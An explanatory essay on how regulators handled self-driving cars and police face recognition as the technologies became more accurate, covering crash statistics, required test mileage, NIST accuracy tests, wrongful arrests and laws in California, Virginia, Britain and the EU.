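On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross its path. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one a few months before, and the lone safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's distraction but also criticized Uber for doing too little about people's known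 tendency to stop paying attention to automation.

Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber later sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a company that develops automated trucks. California's rules for driverless testing still took effect on schedule, two weeks after the crash.

Removing the human driver was less reckless than it sounds, because the driver becomes a weaker safeguard as the car improves. A driver has to stay alert in a car that makes a dangerous mistake every few miles. If the car makes one every 50,000 miles, the driver may go for years without having to intervene, and will probably be thinking about something else when needed. The driver may therefore become nearly useless as a safeguard well before the car is good enough to do without one. The crash in Tempe was a good reason to keep Uber's car off the road, but it is weak evidence that a bored person in the driver's seat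 would make a better car safe.

### How many miles would prove that the cars save lives

Fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose an automated fleet drives $n$ miles without a death. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one, $n$ must satisfy

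$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

which is the rule of three applied to miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The 275 million miles would show only that the fleet was no worse than people, and only if nobody died. Showing that it is better takes much longer. Let $\lambda_0$ be the human death rate and $\lambda_1$ the fleet's true rate, 20 percent lower. The miles needed for 95 percent confidence, with an 80 percent chance that the test detects the difference, are

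$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2 \approx 11 \text{ billion}$$

The same 100 cars would need about 500 years. Halving the difference between the two rates would roughly quadruple the distance, because the difference is squared in the denominator.

Injuries are much easier to study because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that automated vehicles match human drivers, and 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20 percent improvement.

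When California's regulators approved paid service, the fleets had driven a small fraction of the 275 million miles needed to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023, six months before the commission's vote. By the end of October, after the vote, it had driven 7.14 million miles, or 2.6 percent of the distance needed. Cruise had reported about 750,000 driverless miles in the San Francisco data that *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) analyzed. Human drivers would average less than one-tenth of a death over 7.14 million miles, so a record of that length without a death is almost no evidence that driverless vehicles are as safe.

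Companies got permission to remove the driver before they had proved their cars safe, and proof about deaths could hardly have come first. A company can't drive 275 million driverless miles until it is allowed to operate without a driver. It could drive that far with safety drivers, but the result would measure the car and driver together.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to expect it to be safe, so its miles add to confidence that engineers already have. The objection is fair, and counting that earlier confidence could greatly reduce the number of miles needed. But the confidence has to come from simulations, track tests and engineering analysis, most of which the manufacturer carries out. An outsider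 who doesn't trust the manufacturer would still have to rely on the miles driven.

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programs and rules that regulators revise on a schedule as evidence arrives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) later argued for allowing the cars on the road before they are perfect, partly because cars that drive more miles improve faster. The argument is good if the cars are already about as safe as human drivers and somebody can stop the ones that aren't. California had the power to stop them but had set no crash rate at which it would do so.

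### Cruise loses its permits

On October 2, 2023, less than two months after the commission's vote, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, mainly because, it said, the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the car dragging the woman, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide that week, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

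The restriction therefore came back after an accident, but only for Cruise, while Waymo kept its permits. The crash data support treating the two differently. *Initial Indications* found that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile in San Francisco than the human benchmark, and that Cruise's crashed significantly more often under both of its permits. The analysis used reports that companies had to send to regulators. The commission had approved both companies in the same vote because its rules included no crash rate for distinguishing between them.

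Misleading a regulator is especially serious when companies certify their own safety. A car that drags a pedestrian has a software fault, which engineers may be able to fix in a week. But a regulator that no longer believes the company can't rely on its certification, and the DMV had few other grounds for letting Cruise drive.

### Waymo's crash record

Studies of Waymo's driverless cars have consistently found that they crash less often than human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, a group that included Waymo employees, examined the first 7.14 million miles. An early version of their paper reported 85 percent fewer crashes with an injury. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2024, found 80 percent fewer crashes with an injury and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to police.

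The same group's peer-reviewed follow-up in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction the follow-up found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, published an independent check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo with human drivers in the same metropolitan areas and years. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a parking gate touching the car, while people often don't report real crashes. The three researchers therefore read the descriptions of hundreds of incidents and decided for each whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Two of them had to agree on each incident, or all three discussed it.

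Waymo publishes newer figures on its own website, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

| Data | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles | Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with any injury | 82% | about 79–85% |
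| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% | about 85–99% |

The intervals for Waymo's newer data are approximate. They are calculated from the number of crashes and treat the human rate as exactly known. Waymo calculated that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 percent. This implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, which gives a range of 85 to 99 percent for the reduction.

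The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 15 for its cars. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 169 expected for human drivers and 88 for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. The cars were also rear-ended 40 percent less often, but the interval for that estimate includes no improvement.

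### Which human drivers to compare with

In San Francisco, the comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the baseline. Waymo assumes that human drivers there would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues assume 1.27.

Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the human rate by about 1.47. With the same correction, the IIHS baselines are very close to Waymo's in Phoenix (1.95 for both) and Los Angeles (2.54 against 2.49). In San Francisco, the corrected IIHS baseline is only 1.87, and Waymo's is still more than three times as high.

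Most of that remaining difference probably reflects geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and crowded city streets have more crashes. Waymo's approach seems fairer for this purpose, but its result depends on a statistical adjustment. The IIHS method is simpler and probably understates the human crash rate, yet it still found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo in San Francisco. Both methods show Waymo crashing less often there, but they differ on the size of the advantage.

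Critics have several other objections:

- **Freeways.** The comparisons cover only surface streets. Teoh and colleagues found that 22 percent of people's police-reported crashes happen on interstates and freeways.
- **Empty cars.** A crash can't injure a passenger who isn't there. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of crashes were empty, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's recent miles in the state carried no passenger.
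- **Bad drivers.** The human average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep.
- **Old cars.** Some of the benefit may come from newer vehicles rather than better driving.
- **Other companies.** Waymo's results tell us nothing about its competitors, as the Cruise case shows.

Waymo has good evidence that its injury crashes didn't fall just because some of its cars were empty. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle fell by 82 percent, about as much as injury crashes.

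Insurance data partly address the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 86 percent lower and bodily injury claims 90 percent lower than for recent vehicles with modern driver assistance.

The objection about bad drivers is harder to answer. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi would want a comparison with sober taxi drivers, but Waymo acknowledges that no public data allows one across a wide range of crashes. A regulator who wants to know whether replacing the current mix of drivers would reduce injuries should use the average for all drivers, including drunk ones.

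### What the record shows about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time by chance.

Waymo's later total of 271.3 million miles nearly reaches Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths. The company drove about 100 million of its miles in the first half of 2026. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several vehicles stopped in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was not at fault. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about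 580 million.

Here too, the required mileage depends on the baseline. The IIHS data count fatal crashes by vehicle, which gives a rate about twice the national rate of deaths per mile, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each. Against that higher rate, a fleet would need only 136 million miles with no fatal crash, or 215 million with one. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

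The evidence on serious injuries makes it likely that the cars also prevent deaths, because fatal crashes resemble those that cause serious injuries. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's own simulation is weaker evidence than miles on the road, but it bears directly on deaths.

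All of these comparisons also pool many versions of Waymo's software, so they are better evidence about the service so far than about the next update.

### School buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign and flashes its red lights, because children may be about to cross. In 2025 Waymo cars repeatedly drove past such buses. Austin's school district counted about 20 violations within a few months, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. In December Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles.

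No child was hurt in these incidents, so they barely affect an injury rate. But Waymo's cars share the same flaws, so the whole fleet is likely to misread a bus in the same circumstances. A fix, if it works, also reaches every car, whereas human drivers can't all be corrected at once.

A low average crash rate can't replace tests of particular situations, especially those that put children at risk. Teoh and colleagues note that federal investigators opened another inquiry in 2026 after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

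### Heavy trucks, and jobs as a reason for a driver

California's early rules excluded automated vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. The obvious reason was safety, since a loaded truck takes longer to stop and does more damage in a crash.

In 2023 the legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained human operator in every automated heavy truck. Supporters cited safety and jobs. The bill would also have required the DMV to report on both safety and employment before the legislature considered removing the operator. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the DMV's existing powers were sufficient, according to New India Abroad. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

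The DMV lifted the exclusion on April 28, 2026. A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It must drive 500,000 miles in each phase, or 50,000 for lighter vehicles, and write a structured safety case covering its hardware, software and operations. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or keep its vehicles off the road in bad weather. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that the utilities commission's separate rules for robotaxis did not change.

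A safety case requires much more from a company than a certificate does, because the company has to give reasons that others can check. The mileage requirement adds little evidence to the safety case. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A fleet that crashed five times as often would still have a 36 percent chance of completing the required 50,000 miles without a crash. The truck requirement of 500,000 miles is stricter, but it is still less than one five-hundredth of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths.

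In August the California Teamsters sued to overturn the rules, warning that around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs because of them (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). Days later, Aurora and another trucking company, Kodiak, received the first permits to test heavy trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, expects the state's next governor to inherit the dispute and have to weigh workers' concerns against a priority of the technology industry.

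If automated trucks could drive perfectly, the safety argument for requiring a human operator would disappear. The argument for protecting jobs would get stronger, because companies would have no other reason to keep paying drivers. A rule meant to protect jobs is therefore based on principle, not on the technology's current limits.

A rule that keeps a human operator in the cab to protect jobs may be a good one. Truck drivers would suffer most of the harm from automation while shippers and shoppers got most of the benefit, and a legislature is entitled to consider that. But it should compare the rule with other ways of helping drivers, such as retraining or a tax on driverless freight. It also shouldn't count on the operator to make the truck much safer, because once trucks are reliable enough to replace drivers, the person in the cab will have the same trouble paying attention as the safety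 driver in Tempe.

The same mixture of reasons has appeared elsewhere. Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator and a study of the effects on local workers. New York has long required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later for lack of legislative support. Taxi drivers had opposed it. Waymo's safety data probably won't persuade them, since safer robotaxis would hurt their business even more.

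### A human baseline in British law

Britain chose a safety standard for automated vehicles before it removed the human driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. These must aim to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes roads safer overall.

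This is a higher standard than the average driver, because a careful and competent driver isn't drunk or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure. Police record the crashes on a road, but nobody records how many miles careful people drive on it. Waymo's own testing uses a similar simulated driver, who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the danger, but the company says it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because the mileage data don't exist. The British government will therefore have to choose a stand-in for its careful driver, and the choice could matter as much as it does in San Francisco.

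Still, the act sets a standard, which California left to the companies. A manufacturer can't meet it just by deciding that its own test results are good enough, but its vehicles don't have to be perfect.

### Federal rules in the United States

The federal government mainly regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states decide who or what may drive them. The House of Representatives passed a bill for a national framework in 2017, but it never became law.

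Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In June 2025 it raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers, which should remove many minor crashes from the data. But according to Teoh and colleagues, as of July 2026 the agency did not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, while its competitors publish little or nothing, so a regulator could not calculate the competitors' crash rates to compare them with those of human drivers.

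## Police use of face recognition after accuracy improved

Police use face recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, with a database of mugshots or driver's license photos. Several American cities and states restricted this practice between 2019 and 2021, and much of the public argument was about errors, especially with Black people's faces. The software then became much more accurate. Virginia responded by writing a minimum test score for the software into law, which California had not done for driverless cars.

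### The evidence of 2018 and 2019

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale. The programs got these shares of each group wrong:

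| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The programs also did worst on darker women among the South African portraits alone, which were about as sharp as the European ones. The lower quality of some African portraits therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

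*Gender Shades* tested how well software guesses a person's sex, but people widely cited it as a test of how well software identifies people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, did test identification in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), using 189 algorithms and 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people.

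Face recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match occurs when the software matches photos of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a single "accuracy" figure means little without both error rates.

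Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality application photos, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Several algorithms from China had low rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photos partly caused the differences. False non-match rates varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

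A few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* uses this result to argue that bias can't be inherent in the technology. The inference is sound, though the trade group has a commercial interest in it. The result also means that by 2019, racial disparities were a good reason to ban most products but not all of them.

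### Why a search of millions finds the wrong people

A phone compares its owner's face with one stored face. A police search compares one face with everyone in a database, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate for one comparison is $f$ and the database holds $N$ other people, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

and the expected number of false matches is $Nf$.

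Suppose police run 1,000 searches against 5 million photos with software that wrongly matches one pair in a million. Each search returns five wrong matches on average. If half of the suspects are in the database and the software always finds them, the searches return 500 correct matches and 5,000 wrong ones, so about 9 percent of the matches are correct.

If the software's false match rate were 100 times lower, at one pair in 100 million, the same searches would produce 500 correct matches and 50 wrong ones, so 91 percent of the matches would be correct. An officer who arrested everyone the software matched would still arrest an innocent person one time in eleven.

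In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, or about 5 percent, although this was only about one false match per 480,000 comparisons. Amazon responded that police should use a stricter matching threshold than the default, which the ACLU had used.

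The gap between groups in the chance of a false match also grows with the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, gives a hypothetical example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database. The software falsely matches women with other women once in 100,000 comparisons, and men with other men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who is not in the database has an 18 percent chance of returning a false match, compared with 0.8 percent for a man. The calculation doesn't hold for every product, because some search algorithms keep their false alarm rate steady as the database grows.

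Police have traditionally set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, with no threshold for how closely they must resemble the suspect. If the suspect isn't in the database, all 50 are wrong, so the false alarm rate for these searches is 100 percent. A more accurate algorithm doesn't change this, and it may make the officer's job harder because it is better at finding innocent people who look like the suspect.

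### What the restrictions said

The restrictions themselves relied on error rates much less than the public argument did.

| Restriction | What it did | Ground in the text or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, May 2019 | Banned use by city agencies, including police | Surveillance and racial injustice |
| Amazon, June 2020 | Stopped police use of Rekognition for a year | Congress needed time to pass rules |
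| New Orleans, December 2020 | Banned police use | Part of a package of limits on surveillance tools |
| Virginia, 2021 | Barred local police from using it unless a state law expressly authorized it | None stated |

San Francisco's ordinance warned that the technology would "threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". This is a principle-based reason for a restriction, since more accurate software makes monitoring more effective. The ordinance also said that face recognition would worsen racial injustice, which could happen through errors or through police using accurate software mostly in Black neighborhoods. New Orleans banned face recognition together with predictive policing software and devices that imitate phone towers, which suggests that the city was worried about surveillance in general.

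None of the four rules set an accuracy level at which it would end. Error rates mattered more in the arguments for such rules. When Boston was considering a ban in 2020, the police commissioner, William Gross, said that he had no interest in the technology until it was 100 percent accurate, and that as an African American he could be misidentified himself. His objection was clearly based on the technology's current limits, though no software could ever be 100 percent accurate.

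### How accurate the software became

By NIST's count, at least 28 developers had algorithms by 2018 that outperformed the best one from late 2013. The share of searches that missed a person who was in the database fell from about 4 percent in 2014 to 0.2 percent in 2018. In July 2024, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed the person in 0.15 percent of such searches, at a threshold where one search in 1,000 for someone outside the database raised a false alarm. The rankings still change from year to year, and in August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of NIST's search tests.

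In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother, who runs these tests, described adding his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms (Grother, 2026). They ranked it first even when the search photo was taken ten years later and showed him in full profile. Grother thinks a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photo isn't too old, and the new photo is unmanipulated and reasonably good.

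Face recognition still makes more errors for some demographic groups than for others, even though its overall accuracy has improved. According to NIST's December 2025 summary, the leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still produce more false matches among Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced about 200 times as many false matches as searches for Eastern European women, partly because the test database contained more East Asian women. With another, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Some developers have reduced these differences since 2019, so a buyer who chooses carefully can avoid most of the disparity.

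False match rates differ between demographic groups even in good photos. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that these gaps can arise when a group is underrepresented in the training images, while false non-matches depend heavily on lighting and camera angle. Better cameras would therefore help police find more suspects but would not close the gaps in false match rates.

### Virginia's test score

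On April 27, 2022, Virginia replaced its near-ban on police use of face recognition. The new law, the Virginia General Assembly's *VA SB741* (2022), let local police use the technology for listed purposes if the algorithm had scored at least 98 percent "true positives" on one or more relevant NIST datasets, with "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.

This replaced a ban with a performance standard, and the state relied on an independent laboratory instead of the vendors. The state's purchasing office maintains the approval process. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) repeats the same two conditions.

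But the 98 percent requirement addresses the wrong error for a rule meant to protect innocent people. The true positive rate is the share of searches for people in the database that find them, so it reflects only missed matches. Software with its match threshold set to zero would return the entire database and score 100 percent. Protecting an innocent person who looks like a suspect requires a limit on false matches, and the law sets no numerical limit. The second condition could cover false matches, where the large racial gaps were, but the law doesn't define "minimal".

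The score was also easy to reach. A 98 percent rate allows 2 percent of searches to miss, about ten times the miss rate of the best algorithms on good photos four years earlier. A vendor needs to reach the score on only one suitable dataset, even if it fails on others.

The bill summary in LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022) describes a rule of 98 percent "across all demographic groups", which is stricter than the enacted law. Trade press coverage described the law in similar terms. The enacted clause applies the 98 percent only to the overall score, so readers of the summary would have wrongly thought that Virginia had set a numerical standard for every race.

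Critics objected before the law took effect. The ACLU of Virginia (2022) and its allies wrote in March that NIST's methods did not reflect how police use the technology. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, objected that the bill, unlike Colorado's and Washington's, didn't protect people at protests. A better test would have addressed the objection to NIST's methods but would not have added protections for people at protests.

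Clearview AI, which built its database by copying faces from social media, hired six lobbyists who helped push for the rewrite, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. The legislature made the decision, but Clearview stood to gain from it.

Virginia added protections that don't depend on the software's accuracy. Police may not use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant or use the software to track someone through public places in real time. Police departments must publish data on their use of the software, and the legislature ordered a state review, published as the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). These rules probably do more to prevent wrongful arrests than the test score does.

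### New Orleans, San Francisco and Amazon

New Orleans partly lifted its ban in July 2022. The city council allowed police to search still images after a crime, through a state intelligence center, and required reports to the council. Bolts, a magazine about local politics, describes these searches as a last resort for investigating crimes.

Mayor LaToya Cantrell welcomed the change in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022), calling the software a "force multiplying tool" that would help take dangerous criminals off the streets. Her argument is about what police need, so it would have been just as strong if the software had not improved since the ban. A ban based on concerns about surveillance had no special protection against that argument.

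The new limits held only until early 2023, when a private network called Project NOLA began using more than 200 street cameras to alert officers whenever a face matched its watchlist. The alerts continued until April 2025. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation* reports at least 34 arrests after such alerts, none of which police reported to the council. After the Washington Post revealed the arrangement, an ordinance was proposed to legalize live searches, but its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that in December 2025 the alerts remained suspended and the 2022 rules still applied.

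San Francisco's ban was still in force in 2024, when the Washington Post reported that the city's police had asked other agencies at least five times to run searches for them. Congress had passed no rules by the time Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" in 2021. Amazon still described the moratorium as in force in early 2024. It can end the moratorium whenever it likes, and has never announced an accuracy level or any other condition for doing so.

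### Arrests that followed a match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The police had searched a database with a poor still from the shop's security video, and the software had returned his driver's license photo. They had then shown a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and the contractor had picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

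The contractor's choice added very little to the software's match, although it looked like a second piece of evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and anyone who then compared his photo with the video would probably notice the same resemblance. Both identifications could therefore easily be wrong for the same reason.

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition result alone, or use a result to put someone in a photo lineup without other evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to audit its cases back to 2017. In 2023, before the settlement, Detroit police had arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face recognition match and a lineup. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the video was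 not visibly pregnant.

Detroit's police chief, James Craig, had said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if officers used it alone. His estimate is compatible with NIST's results because the two describe different things. NIST mostly tests cooperative people in front of decent cameras, and its accuracy scores cover searches for people who are in the database. Detroit's police were searching with grainy stills, often of people who weren't in the database.

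Poor images can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother gives an example in which an image of 32 by 24 pixels receives a high similarity score with another person's face. The product a department owns may also differ from the one that did well in testing. Grother and colleagues noted that developers had submitted prototypes, and advised buyers to test their own algorithm on their own images. A department that keeps using old software does not benefit from the improved accuracy.

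Police departments usually answer that a person checks every result. Like a safety driver in a self-driving car, that person is a weak safeguard. In a 2015 experiment, the psychologist David White and colleagues gave people lists of possible matches from the kind of software that screens passport applications. The participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although specially trained examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. Grother considers current algorithms far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, so an untrained officer is now often less reliable than the software being checked.

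Wrongful arrests have continued as the algorithms improved:

- **Tennessee and North Dakota.** A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false match. Her complaint alleges that North Dakota police treated it as probable cause without corroborating evidence, as reported by McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.
- **Jacksonville, Florida.** Police treated the software's candidates as probable cause instead of leads to investigate, according to McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.
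- **Florence, Kentucky.** A detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The department's own policy allowed the software only as a source of leads.

In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling sets no error rate below which a match alone would justify an arrest. This is reasonable even if the software never errs, because a correct match identifies the person in a picture but doesn't show that they committed a crime.

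CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in recent years, as of June 2026. The number is small, but nobody can turn it into a rate because most police departments don't publish how many searches they run, and a suspect who accepts a plea deal may never learn that software was involved. The arrests are strong evidence that a high test score doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, but they don't show whether it is becoming rarer.

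### Whether accuracy was the wrong argument

Some critics saw the weakness of the accuracy argument before any of these restrictions existed. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that Black people had no reason to want software that recognized them better, because police would use it against them. In 2018, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called for a complete ban. They thought face recognition would change how people behave in public, because someone might be identifying them at any time.

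The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, takes the same position. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) restates the group's view that police use is too dangerous whether the software is "fully accurate or not". That view is close to Anthropic's reason for refusing mass surveillance.

Campaigners had a practical reason to talk about errors, since legislators would listen. A false arrest harms an identifiable person, while the loss of anonymity in public affects everyone a little. The ACLU chose members of Congress for its Rekognition test because they would notice being mistaken for criminals, and several wrote to Amazon to demand answers. Talking about errors also did some good, since developers began working on the racial gaps in accuracy after researchers had measured them.

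Once legislators in Virginia understood the problem as inaccuracy, an accuracy test looked like a solution. People who objected to surveillance then had to start a new argument when legislators were already moving to lift the ban. Campaigners could have avoided some of this by objecting to both inaccuracy and surveillance from the start, as San Francisco's ordinance did. But San Francisco is limited evidence for the effect of wording, because the city is also very liberal. New Orleans partly reversed its ban even though the ban came in a package against surveillance.

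### The European Union's limits on live identification

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions. The act's preamble says such systems can affect the private lives of much of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from gathering in public. It also says technical inaccuracies can lead to discrimination, but the prohibition itself sets no accuracy threshold.

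Hungary illustrates why the EU might want such a rule. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended, so that they could be fined. A more accurate system would lead to fewer mistaken fines, but it would be worse for the marchers because the authorities could identify more of them.

The exceptions depend on the purpose of a search. A member state may pass a law that lets its police use live identification for three purposes:

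- to find missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- to locate suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Police must also have assessed the effect on fundamental rights. The exceptions worry privacy groups because a city must install the cameras and software before it can search for even one missing child, and it can then use them for other purposes if the law changes.

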